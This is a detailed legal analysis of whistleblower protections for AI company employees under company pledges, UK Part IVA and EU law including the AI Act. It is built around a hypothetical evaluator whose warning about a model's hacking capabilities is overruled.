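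Trade secrets are more complicated because a duty to keep them exists even without a contract. The company can give up its own claim, but not the claim of a chip supplier or cloud provider whose secrets appear in the same document. This will probably not matter if the evaluator publishes only the memo recording her managers' decision, but it could if she publishes part of the training recipe.

Wrongfully disclosing a trade secret can also be a crime, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for some confidential reports to officials and lawyers, but not for publication. A company could still reduce the risk by wording its promise as permission to publish. Publication is wrongful largely because the owner has not consented, so prosecutors would find it harder to charge someone who had consent in advance. A promise not to sue, without that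 permission, would leave the person more exposed to prosecution.

### Visas and future jobs

Many employees of AI companies work in the United States on visas, such as the H-1B, that depend on their employer's sponsorship. For them, dismissal can mean leaving the country and losing years of progress towards permanent residency. Once the job has ended, the company cannot restore their status or give them permission to stay and work while their complaint is pending. Gitau and colleagues propose that the government grant that permission for up to two years at a time.

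A company can only partly prevent blacklisting, because it can promise not to warn others against the evaluator but cannot make a competitor trust her with secrets. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the AI testing organisation METR, described milder pressures in the forum discussion *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*. A company may become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues.

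Signing the 2024 letter did not end the careers of Saunders and Ziegler, who later joined Anthropic, or Nanda, who still leads a team at Google DeepMind, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. But they had asked for the right to publish confidential information without publishing any, and an employer might be less forgiving of someone who had published it.

### The legal form of the promise

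The signers asked companies to "commit" to the principles without saying how. The form of the commitment matters because an employee could rely on some kinds in court but not others.

| Form | Who could enforce it | After a change of management |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Usually nobody, though a court might protect someone who had reasonably relied on it | New leaders can drop it |
| Company policy | Mainly the company; employees where a court treats the policy as part of their contract | New leaders can rewrite it for the future |
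| Amended NDA | The employee, as a defence if the company sues for breach | It stays in force until both sides agree to change it |
| Covenant not to sue | The employee, as a defence against the claims it lists | It still binds the company, and should say that it binds any buyer too |

A company that breaks a pledge faces little more than embarrassment. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies' commitments included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Two days later, Koch writes, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator.

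Policies are more detailed, but the company that writes them can replace them. When OpenAI did so in January 2026, the change mostly helped staff, but nothing in the process would have prevented a change that hurt them. AIWI warns that OpenAI's protections against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding.

Under an amended NDA, last-resort disclosure would not be a breach. A covenant not to sue, which is a binding promise never to bring certain claims, could cover trade-secret claims as well as contract claims. Both would still bind the company after the executives who signed them had left, but neither would stop it from dismissing the evaluator or excluding her from a share sale. To prevent that, she would need matching clauses in her employment contract and equity documents. A company could also offer a weaker version of these protections to all later hires.

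No careful lawyer would let a company sign any of this without defining when other processes have "failed".

### "Does not intend to enforce"

OpenAI's emails to former staff in May 2024 show how a few words can change what a company has promised. Saunders quoted one in which the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, OpenAI told Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" in his agreement. The second email ends the obligation, while the first only describes the company's plans, which new managers could change.

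Even the release had gaps. Schlatter noticed that he apparently still had to keep the agreement's existence secret, so he could not announce that he was free of it until he had asked for permission. Barnes, who received a mixture of both wordings, pointed out in *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* that her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. She thought the legal status of an email from one side was unclear. A court might well hold OpenAI to what it wrote, but she would have to go to court to find out, whereas a one-page amendment signed by both parties would have settled the matter.

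Other companies have used similar language. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had removed such terms from its standard severance agreements and would not enforce the old ones. In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers were petitioning against a non-disparagement agreement that applied even after they left. Google said it did not plan to enforce the agreement against former staff, and had begun removing it from new contracts but not from old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee concluded that if the agreement was unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people. Google may just have been slow to update the old contracts, but if it has no use for the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it.

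### Whether such a promise would be credible

Mowshowitz doesn't think any promise not to retaliate is credible, and he expects the fourth principle as written to do more harm than good. But he distinguishes punishment inside the company, such as dismissal, from loss of equity and from a lawsuit for damages. He finds it "highly reasonable" to ask, at a minimum, that companies not sue or blackball people for sounding the alarm. Beyond that he would rely on an honour system, in which an employee who thinks the danger is great enough breaks the rules and accepts the consequences.

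His doubt seems right about dismissal, since the company chooses what reason to give. It seems too strong about lawsuits, because the evaluator would know if her employer sued her, and a covenant would give her a defence that didn't depend on the company's goodwill. Blackballing is more awkward, because he thinks it reasonable to ask companies to give it up, yet she might never find out that it had happened.

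An advantage of the honour system is that people rarely give up $700,000 over a trivial complaint. But the risk of losing so much deters some people more than others. Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his wealth, while a colleague with the same evidence, a young family and an H-1B visa might reasonably keep quiet. The honour system would therefore discourage some of the most serious warnings along with the frivolous ones.

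Hilton argues for a public assurance because AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary safety commitments, and the public has no good way to check whether companies keep them. His example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. He considers it well drafted, but says the staff who carry it out may not get enough time to do the work properly and can complain only to the company. If everyone knew that staff could speak out without retaliation, he argues, the company's other commitments would be easier to believe.

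One might object that a promise not to retaliate only backs up one unverifiable promise with another. Hilton could partly answer that outsiders may never learn that a company rushed a safety test, but an employee dismissed for publishing will know about the dismissal and have a strong reason to tell them. The dispute over OpenAI's three researchers shows why this answer is only partial, since the public knows about the dismissals but still can't tell whether they were retaliation.

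Barnes favours another way of checking commitments, which she credits to a colleague named Paul. A company would mark certain public statements, and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions to them for everyone to read. This would serve much of Hilton's purpose while revealing far less than a leaked memo, though it would also need the company's cooperation.

### Whether any company has adopted it

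No leading AI company has publicly adopted the fourth principle, though several have moved towards the first by dropping non-disparagement terms. Anthropic has perhaps gone furthest on confidentiality. AIWI reports that Anthropic alone received full marks in the Future of Life Institute's index for stating explicitly that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored 0. But "whistleblowing" can mean a report to a regulator, and Anthropic has not promised in that statement to protect someone who gives a confidential memo to a newspaper.

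OpenAI's policy already defines retaliation broadly enough. The definition includes dismissal, demotion, harassment and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. But it applies only to people who exercise their rights under the policy, so OpenAI could adopt much of the fourth principle by adding last-resort disclosure to those rights.

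## Public disclosure under UK whistleblowing law

Staff of AI companies in Great Britain already have a legal right to part of what the right-to-warn signers asked for. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 created this right by adding Part IVA to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Northern Ireland has its own legislation. Under Part IVA's tiered scheme, a worker must meet few conditions to tell her employer, more to tell a regulator and still more to tell the public. Parliament passed the 1998 Act after a series of scandals and disasters. In many of them, according to a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), staff had known of serious irregularities but were afraid to speak out.

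### What a worker may disclose

Under section 43B, a worker must disclose information, not just an opinion. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offence,
- a breach of a legal obligation,
- a miscarriage of justice,
- danger to the health or safety of any individual,
- damage to the environment,
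- sexual harassment, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 added from April 2026,
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

A disclosure may concern something that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, whether in the UK or abroad. A London employee can therefore disclose a danger created by a decision in California.

British whistleblower law covers reports of danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken any law, so the signers' complaint that such laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts is much less true there. An employee who reasonably believes that a legal product launch will endanger people can meet the law's test, and she keeps her protection if she turns out to be wrong.

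The word "likely" could leave warnings about remote catastrophes unprotected. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about breaches of legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. Even if the same reading applies to safety, an employee who puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent could argue that her warning qualifies. The Act requires only that someone is likely to be endangered, and a 5 percent risk of death endangers people even if they will probably survive. That argument seems sound for a danger she can demonstrate in a test, but a tribunal may be less willing to accept it for one that rests on a forecast about future systems.

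Some of the signers' concerns, such as deeper inequality and misinformation, fall outside the list unless they involve, for example, a breach of a legal obligation.

The public-interest condition should rarely be an obstacle. The government's guidance for official recipients of disclosures, *Whistleblowing* (2026), lists four factors that a tribunal may consider: how many people the wrongdoing affects, how important the affected interest is, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the wrongdoer is. All four would weigh strongly in favour of a disclosure about a large company that knowingly releases a dangerous model to millions of users.

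### Telling the employer or a regulator

A worker who reports to her employer under section 43C has no further conditions to meet. If the employer has authorised a procedure for reporting to someone else, such as an outside hotline, a report through that procedure counts as a report to the employer. A worker who tells a lawyer in order to get legal advice also has no further conditions to meet.

Section 43F covers reports to a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other recipient that the government has designated by order for particular subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's remit and that her information and allegations are substantially true. She doesn't have to report to her employer first.

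No prescribed person appears to have frontier AI as its subject. The government's list of recipients, *Whistleblowing* (updated November 2025), includes several whose remits touch on it. Ofcom takes reports about online services regulated under the Online Safety Act, the Information Commissioner about data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority about services that harm consumers. The list's update history records that an order added recipients and changed some remits from 2 June 2026. The order probably still left frontier AI without a dedicated recipient. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) noted that the UK had no legislative framework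 for frontier AI safety and that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator.

The best available candidate is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Its remit includes dangers to the public from work activities, and releasing a dangerous model is arguably such an activity. The worker needs only a reasonable belief that it is. It is unclear whether the HSE could do anything useful with a report about a model's hacking skills, since it usually deals with factories and building sites.

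The AI Security Institute has the expertise to judge such a report. But unless the government prescribes it as a recipient of whistleblowing disclosures, an employee who gives it her test results in confidence has to meet the same legal conditions as one who gives them to a newspaper. A tribunal would no doubt view her choice of recipient more favourably, but that would not guarantee her protection.

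There are two easy remedies. The government could prescribe the institute without a new Act, since section 43F lets the Secretary of State designate recipients by order and does not require them to be regulators. One such order, the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2025, came into force about six weeks after the minister made it. A company could also act on its own by naming the institute in its reporting procedure. Under section 43C, a report to the institute would then count as a report to the employer, for which the conditions for protection are the easiest to meet in the Act.

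### Telling the public

Section 43G governs most disclosures to the press or on social media. The worker must meet four conditions:

- She reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
- She does not make the disclosure for personal gain.
- At least one of three gateways is open to her.
- It is reasonable for her to make the disclosure in all the circumstances.

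The gateways are:

- Fear of retaliation: she reasonably believes her employer will penalise her if she tells it or a prescribed person.
- Fear of a cover-up: no prescribed person exists for the matter, and she reasonably believes that someone is likely to hide or destroy the evidence if she tells her employer.
- An earlier report: she has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.

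Unlike the fourth principle, the gateway for an earlier report does not require that report to have failed. Failure is only one of the things that a tribunal weighs when it decides whether the disclosure was reasonable. The full list of statutory factors is:

- the identity of the person who receives the information,
- the seriousness of the matter,
- whether it is continuing or likely to occur in future,
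- whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else,
- after an earlier report, what the recipient did about it or might reasonably have been expected to do,
- after an earlier report to the employer, whether the worker followed any procedure that the employer had authorised.

The confidentiality factor concerns duties the employer owes to others, such as customers and suppliers. The employer's own interest in secrecy is not a listed factor, though a tribunal could still consider it among "all the circumstances". Part IVA does not exclude trade secrets either.

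Two tribunal decisions applied the test to disclosures to the press. In *Kay v Northumbria Healthcare NHS Trust* (2001), a hospital ward manager complained internally about a shortage of beds for elderly patients and learned there was no money to fix it. The manager then wrote a satirical open letter to the Prime Minister for a local newspaper, and the trust took disciplinary action. The tribunal held that the Act protected the letter because the matter was of serious public concern and the manager could not reasonably expect the trust to act on the internal complaint. In *Collins v National Trust* (2006), a tribunal protected an employee who had given a local newspaper a confidential report about contamination at a site the public used.

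*Kay* suggests that a polite refusal can be enough to justify going public, and *Collins* suggests that a worker can sometimes leak a document as well as describe it. But neither decision binds other tribunals, and both concerned dangers that newspaper readers could easily understand. The documents were also of no use to anyone who wanted to cause harm, whereas some of what an AI company keeps secret could be.

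Section 43H removes the gateway conditions when the matter is "of an exceptionally serious nature", so a worker can go public without telling anyone else first. She must still reasonably believe that what she discloses is true, not act for personal gain and behave reasonably. The only factor the Act lists for judging whether she behaved reasonably under this section is the identity of the recipient.

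The Act doesn't define "exceptionally serious", and the government's guidance leaves the question to tribunals. Section 43H is riskier for the worker than it looks, because the matter apparently has to be exceptionally serious in fact, not just in the worker's reasonable belief. An employee who publishes evidence of what she believes is a catastrophic danger could therefore lose her protection if a tribunal with no special knowledge of AI considers it merely serious.

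### Gagging clauses, crimes and remedies

Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and her employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This applies to NDAs, non-disparagement agreements and settlements. If OpenAI had used its 2024 exit agreements in London, those agreements could not lawfully have stopped a former employee from making a disclosure that met the conditions of section 43G.

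Section 43J voids a non-disparagement clause only to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A London researcher who has signed such a clause may disclose a dangerous test result under the Act, but the clause still binds her if she merely wants to call the company reckless. She also can't be certain that the clause is void when she makes the disclosure, because a tribunal can only decide afterwards whether it met the conditions.

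A disclosure is not protected if the worker commits an offence by making it. The obvious examples involve official secrets. Giving a trade secret to a newspaper is not generally a crime in Britain, although the National Security Act 2023 makes it one in some cases involving foreign powers.

A worker punished for a protected disclosure can take the employer to an employment tribunal. Section 47B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 forbids "any detriment", which is broad enough to include demotion, exclusion from a share sale or a retaliatory lawsuit. The employer is also liable for mistreatment by its agents and by the worker's colleagues, though in the case of colleagues it has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Once a worker complains of a detriment, the employer has to show why it acted as it did. The right-to-warn signers did not ask for this last rule, but it closely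 resembles the one that lawyers want Congress to adopt for AI whistleblowers.

Dismissing an employee because of a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, however short her service, and compensation is uncapped. She can also apply for interim relief within seven days of dismissal. If the tribunal thinks her claim is likely to succeed, it can order the company to take her back or keep paying her until the full hearing. According to MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?*, a tribunal can cut an award by up to 25 percent if the worker acted in bad faith, for example because of a grudge. Until 2013, a worker who acted in bad faith could lose protection altogether. Merely threatening to disclose something is not protected, according to the same guide.

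These remedies have gaps that would affect AI staff in particular. Employees of American companies often hold shares in the US parent, which may not be their legal employer. If the parent cancelled an employee's shares, she would have to show that the parent had acted as her employer's agent or find some other claim. Section 47B also does not cover ordinary blacklisting, because a competitor that refuses to hire her is not her employer.

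An employer can also argue that it punished a worker for something other than the disclosure. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to prove it was insecure and then told the school. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, which the Act did not protect. An AI company could claim that it dismissed an employee for copying restricted files, whatever she did with them later. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing its three safety researchers.

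### The evaluator in London

Suppose that the evaluator whose managers overruled her warning about network break-ins works in London. Her finding qualifies on at least one ground, because the Act covers information that tends to show that a criminal offence is likely. Breaking into a network is a crime, and the Act does not specify who must commit it. If she can show that hospitals or power companies are plausible targets, she can also cite a danger to health and safety.

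Under section 43G, she has good grounds to believe the results because she ran the tests herself, and she isn't selling her story. She already meets one of the section's alternative conditions, because telling her managers normally counts as telling her employer. The cover-up condition may be unavailable if the HSE is a prescribed person for the danger, but she doesn't need it.

The remaining condition is that her disclosure be reasonable. If she went to a newspaper the next morning, the company would point out that she had ignored its reporting procedure. Her position would be much stronger if she reported through the hotline and to the HSE on the day her managers overruled her, explained that the launch was 21 days away and asked for an answer within two weeks. If nobody had acted by day 18, she could argue that a responsible company would have. Unlike the fourth principle read literally,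 section 43G would not make her wait for the company's reply deadline to pass, and a tribunal can take the launch date into account.

Her choice of material matters too.

- The memo and the test scores are the best things to publish, since they show the danger and the company's decision to accept it.
- The training recipe does not show any danger, so it may not be qualifying information at all. If it contains a supplier's secrets, the confidentiality factor also counts against her.
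- The prompts could cost her everything. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply material, including data, in the belief that someone is likely to use it to break into computers. If publishing the prompts amounted to that offence, the disclosure would get no protection.

She should also avoid publishing everything in one file. A tribunal asks whether it was reasonable to make "the disclosure", and it might not separate a justified leak of the memo from an unjustified leak of the recipe.

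Section 43H might not protect her as a fallback. Help with break-ins is serious, but a tribunal might not find it exceptionally serious because criminals already have other tools. Her case would be stronger if the company planned an irreversible release of the model's weights, or if a test showed that the model gave real help with a biological weapon.

On balance, she would have a good claim if she used the internal procedure first and published only the memo and the scores. But she would be risking her job, because a tribunal would not rule on her claim until long after she had published.

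### Reform

Most of the recent changes to the law do not concern AI. Besides the addition of sexual harassment, ministers have continued to extend the list of prescribed persons. In June 2026 they added the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security, as it announced in *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). AI evaluators should arguably have a prescribed regulator to report to, as door staff do.

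A government-commissioned research report, *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, collects suggestions for change. A commentary in the National Law Review treats the number of recommendations as evidence that the framework needs significant improvement. Written evidence to a UK Parliament bill committee describes the employment tribunal as "a poor place for examination of these concerns". It argues that once someone has spoken up, attention should shift from that person to whether their suspicions are correct.

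This criticism applies especially well to AI. A tribunal decides whether an employer mistreated a worker. It does not test the model or stop the launch, and its judgment may come after the company has replaced the model. Still, compensation has some value as a deterrent, and no tribunal could do a safety regulator's job.

Parliament has begun to look at AI whistleblowers specifically. In October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry, hearing first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns and then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, a month later, listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework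 for AI safety. The committee also identified the lack of any power to halt a deployment. The two gaps are related, because a confidential report is of limited use if the recipient cannot act on it.

### Comparison with the fourth principle

| | Fourth principle | Part IVA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary promise by a company | Statutory right that a contract cannot remove |
| People covered | Current and former employees | Workers in Great Britain, past and present, including agency staff and some contractors |
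| Subject | Any "risk-related" information | A fixed list, including danger to health or safety |
| Belief in its truth | No stated requirement | Reasonable belief that it is substantially true |
| Motive | No stated requirement | Not for personal gain |
| When a worker may go public | After other processes fail, or at once if no adequate process exists | After an earlier report, or without one if she reasonably fears retaliation or a cover-up, or the matter is exceptionally serious |
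| Who decides whether she was entitled to | Not stated | A tribunal, after the event |
| Limit on how much to reveal | Nothing "unnecessarily" | Whatever is reasonable in the circumstances |
| Trade secrets | Included, on Saunders's reading | Not excluded, but breach of a duty to third parties counts against her |
| Disclosures that are crimes | Not addressed | No protection |
| Retaliation | Not defined | Any detriment by the employer, its staff or its agents |
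| Remedy | None stated | Compensation and, after dismissal, possible interim relief |

UK law has a stricter test than the right-to-warn principles for what a worker must believe, but it doesn't make her wait as long before going public. The law shows that a rule on last-resort disclosure can work without a precise definition of "failed", provided that someone independent can judge the result. It also meets the objection to the letter in Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that voluntary commitments are unenforceable without legal requirements behind them.

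The fourth principle would still benefit staff in London. It covers a wider range of risks than Part IVA and could give them certainty before they publish, which Part IVA cannot. A company could provide that certainty by agreeing in advance that, if an employee has used its reporting procedure and received no adequate answer by a fixed date, it will not dispute that going public was reasonable.

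## Public disclosure under EU whistleblowing law

EU law also protects some employees who take confidential information to the press, but only if the information concerns a breach of EU law. In Britain, by contrast, a danger to health or safety can be enough. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets out the EU rules and required member states to pass their own laws implementing them by 17 December 2021. An employee normally relies on her country's law, which may give whistleblowers more protection than the directive requires, but not less.

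Some member states seem to protect whistleblowers less than EU law requires. Every member state had adopted a whistleblowing law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to whistleblowing under the EU's AI Act. But in 2024 the European Commission found that several of these laws covered too few kinds of breach or protected people too weakly against retaliation. Countries also differ on when an employee may go public, and often add their own restrictions.

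### Who qualifies and what they may report

The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including freelancers, shareholders, board members, trainees, suppliers' staff, job applicants and people who have left. It therefore protects contractors, outside testers and board members, whom the fourth principle omits. The ban on retaliation also extends to people who help with a report and to colleagues and relatives who might suffer for it. Protection does not depend on citizenship. According to Koivula and Koch, a person who works in the EU on a foreign contract qualifies, as does someone who works elsewhere on an EU contract. A colleague who works in San Francisco on a Californian contract presumably does not qualify.

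The range of subjects is narrower. A breach is an act or omission in one of the areas of EU law the directive lists, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, data protection, network security and financial services. It may be unlawful, or comply with the wording of the rules but "defeat the object or the purpose" of them. One example in the directive is an arrangement that gains a tax advantage by defeating the purpose of the tax law.

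The breach need not have happened yet if it is "very likely to occur". This threshold, though worded more strictly than the British test, applies to the breach and not to the harm. An employee who puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent can still qualify if her company is very likely to break a safety rule.

A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the directive's scope. Unsubstantiated rumours and facts that are already fully public do not qualify. According to the recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, she keeps her protection if she makes an honest mistake, and her motives are irrelevant (European Union, 2019). British law, by contrast, does not protect public disclosures made for personal gain.

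An employee who misreads the AI Act but reasonably believes that the information falls within the whistleblowing law's scope still qualifies for protection. This could matter a great deal for AI, because courts have hardly begun to settle what the AI Act requires.

### Reports to the company or to an authority

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, they must tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do, and why. If they are still deciding, they should say so, which means they can probably meet the deadline without reaching a decision.

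National authorities also have seven days to acknowledge a report. They then have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. An authority that lacks the power to address the breach must pass the report to one that has it.

An employee may report directly to an authority. Member states must encourage people to report internally first when the company can deal with the breach and they see no risk of retaliation, but Article 10 does not make internal reporting a condition of protection.

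The rules on anonymity are weaker than the right-to-warn signers wanted, because each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. But someone who reports anonymously keeps her protection if her employer later identifies her.

### When Article 15 protects publication

A person who goes public has to meet only one of three conditions:

- **No action in time:** she reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline for feedback.
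- **Public danger:** she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- **Poor prospects:** she has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably not get the breach dealt with. The directive's examples are cases where someone may hide or destroy the evidence, or where the authority is colluding with the culprit.

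An unanswered internal report does not meet the condition about inaction. Koivula and Koch describe this condition as open to people who have reported "internally or externally", but Article 15 requires a report to an authority. Saunders's imaginary employee Eve talks to a reporter after 30 days without a reply. She would qualify on this ground only if she had also reported to an authority and waited longer.

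The directive gives more guidance than the signers did on what counts as failure. Under its recitals, whether follow-up was appropriate depends on objective criteria, based on the authority's duty to check the allegations and end any breach. The employee's dissatisfaction with the follow-up is not enough to show that it was inappropriate, and an authority may act appropriately by closing a clearly minor case. The phrase "appropriate action" resembles wording that Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete from the US bill, but it is less of a problem in the directive, which attaches a deadline and a standard to it.

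The condition about danger requires no earlier report. The employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may" constitute a danger, not proof that the danger was real. This condition is considerably easier to meet than the British rule for exceptionally serious matters.

### Contracts, lawsuits and trade secrets

Under Article 21, a person who meets the directive's conditions does not breach "any restriction on disclosure of information" and incurs no liability for the disclosure, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection overrides NDAs and loyalty clauses, and the recitals extend it to criminal as well as civil liability. It does not cover superfluous information. If an employee publishes a memo that reveals a breach and also a supplier's price list that does not, she apparently has immunity only for the memo.

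She also has some protection for how she obtained the material. The recitals cover an employee who breaches her contract by copying documents or taking them off the premises, and one who reads a colleague's emails or opens files she doesn't normally use. This immunity does not apply if obtaining the material was itself a crime, such as hacking. A company that dismissed a whistleblower for copying restricted files would therefore have a weaker argument in the EU than in Britain.

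If the company sues the whistleblower over trade secrets, defamation or breach of copyright, she can rely on the disclosure to have the case dismissed. According to the recitals, the company then has to prove that she did not meet the directive's conditions. Disclosing a trade secret is lawful if she meets those conditions.

The directive also deals with several of the penalties that a voluntary promise would struggle to cover:

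- Article 19 bans retaliation of any kind, including financial loss and blacklisting under an industry-wide agreement, even an informal one.
- Once she shows that she made a disclosure and suffered a detriment, whoever imposed it must prove that they had "duly justified grounds". This need not be her employer, so the rule could reach an American parent company that cancelled her shares, though enforcing a judgment there might be hard.
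- Article 24 prevents any agreement or policy from waiving or limiting her rights, including a clause that sends future disputes to private arbitration.

Member states must also penalise people who retaliate, as well as people who knowingly publish false information.

#### The Trade Secrets Directive

Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) provides a separate exception. A court must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided they acted to protect the general public interest. Another exception covers freedom of expression, including the freedom of the media.

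According to Abazi (2016), the Commission gave little attention to whistleblowers in its original proposal, and the European Parliament pushed for better exceptions. In its summary of the directive, the Parliament explains that trade secret protection does not cover disclosures that serve the public interest by revealing directly relevant misconduct.

The trade secrets exception covers "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" as well as "illegal activity", so it seems to include some conduct that breaks no law. It could help an employee who reveals a reckless but legal decision. But it is only a defence against trade secret claims, and it does not stop her employer from dismissing her. It also depends on her purpose, unlike protection under the Whistleblower Directive, which applies regardless of motive.

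#### Classified and privileged information

The Whistleblower Directive leaves national security to the member states and does not affect their rules on classified information. An employee who published classified test results could not use Article 21 as a defence against prosecution under those rules. This exclusion could become important if AI companies test more of their models with security agencies. A company cannot classify its own documents, so a memo it marks "secret" does not fall under those rules.

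The directive also preserves the confidentiality of lawyer-client communications. If a company's managers recorded a decision to launch a dangerous model in a request for legal advice, an employee who leaked that document would be in a weaker position than one who leaked ordinary meeting minutes.

### How the AI Act extends the directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* page, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them, although the Act is not on the directive's own list of EU laws. According to Koivula and Koch, this protection applies from 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee could qualify only if the same facts also breached a law on the list, such as one on product safety or data protection.

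Lawmakers amended the AI Act just before that date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 87 unchanged but postpones the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until the requirements apply, staff who work on those systems will often have no breach of them to report.

The amendments also add new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent. An employee who finds that her company is selling such an image generator now has a clear breach to report.

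Article 55 is the main provision for the most capable models. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk and to keep the models secure. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity for such a model as an example of a reportable breach.

National law may still have gaps. Many countries' whistleblower laws list the EU rules they cover, and Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act. An employee in such a country could argue that Article 87 binds the courts directly, because the AI Act is a regulation and needs no national law to take effect. This is a good argument, but few people would want to be the first to make it in court.

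#### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel called the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025. The Commission invites reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of these models or of other AI systems the Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The Office also takes ordinary complaints, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that these are not anonymous.

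According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* reported that legal protection against retaliation for AI Act reports would begin more than eight months after the tool's launch. Until that protection began in August 2026, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on the Office's promise of confidentiality.

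The Office is the right place for a report about a frontier model because the Commission has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models under the Act. The 2026 amendments also let it inspect premises, copy records and question staff when it supervises AI systems, including many that companies build on their own models. Britain has no equivalent recipient for such reports. The Office gives the EU much of what the signers wanted from an official channel, but not the separate expert organisation that could warn the public in general terms.

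It is less clear whether a report to the Office alone starts the waiting period after which an employee can go public with legal protection. Article 6 protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. But the deadline in Article 15 refers to the duties of national authorities, and the Office is not one. A court would probably accept the Office's own three-month limit, especially as it matches the directive's. Koivula and Koch still expect reporting through a national authority to give the strongest protection, and an employee can avoid the uncertainty by reporting to both.

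### The evaluator in Munich

If the evaluator worked in Munich, she would first have to connect her finding to a breach. If her company's model had systemic risk under the AI Act, she could argue that launching it without adequate safeguards would violate the duty to mitigate that risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats help with cyberattacks as a systemic risk, which would support her argument.

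The company could object that no breach is possible yet, because under Recital 25 of the Act (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* page), the Act's provisions should not apply to product testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur. A launch date three weeks away and a memo in which managers accept the test results are strong evidence that a breach is very likely.

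The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If a company released a model everywhere except the EU, a whistleblower would probably have no breach of the Act to report, although attackers elsewhere could still use the model against European hospitals.

In this example, her managers overrule her on Monday 11 January 2027. The same day, she reports both through the company's channel and directly to Germany's Federal External Reporting Office and the AI Office.

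| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | She sends all three reports |
| 18 January | 7 | Deadline for the company and the German office to acknowledge them |
| 20 January | 9 | The AI Office should have confirmed receipt |
| 29 January | 18 | The AI Office should have told her whether it is competent |
| 1 February | 21 | The company launches the model |
| 11 April | 90 | Normal deadline for feedback from the authorities |
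| 18 April | 97 | Last date for the company's feedback, if it acknowledged her report on day 7 |
| 11 July | 181 | Extended deadline for feedback from the authorities |

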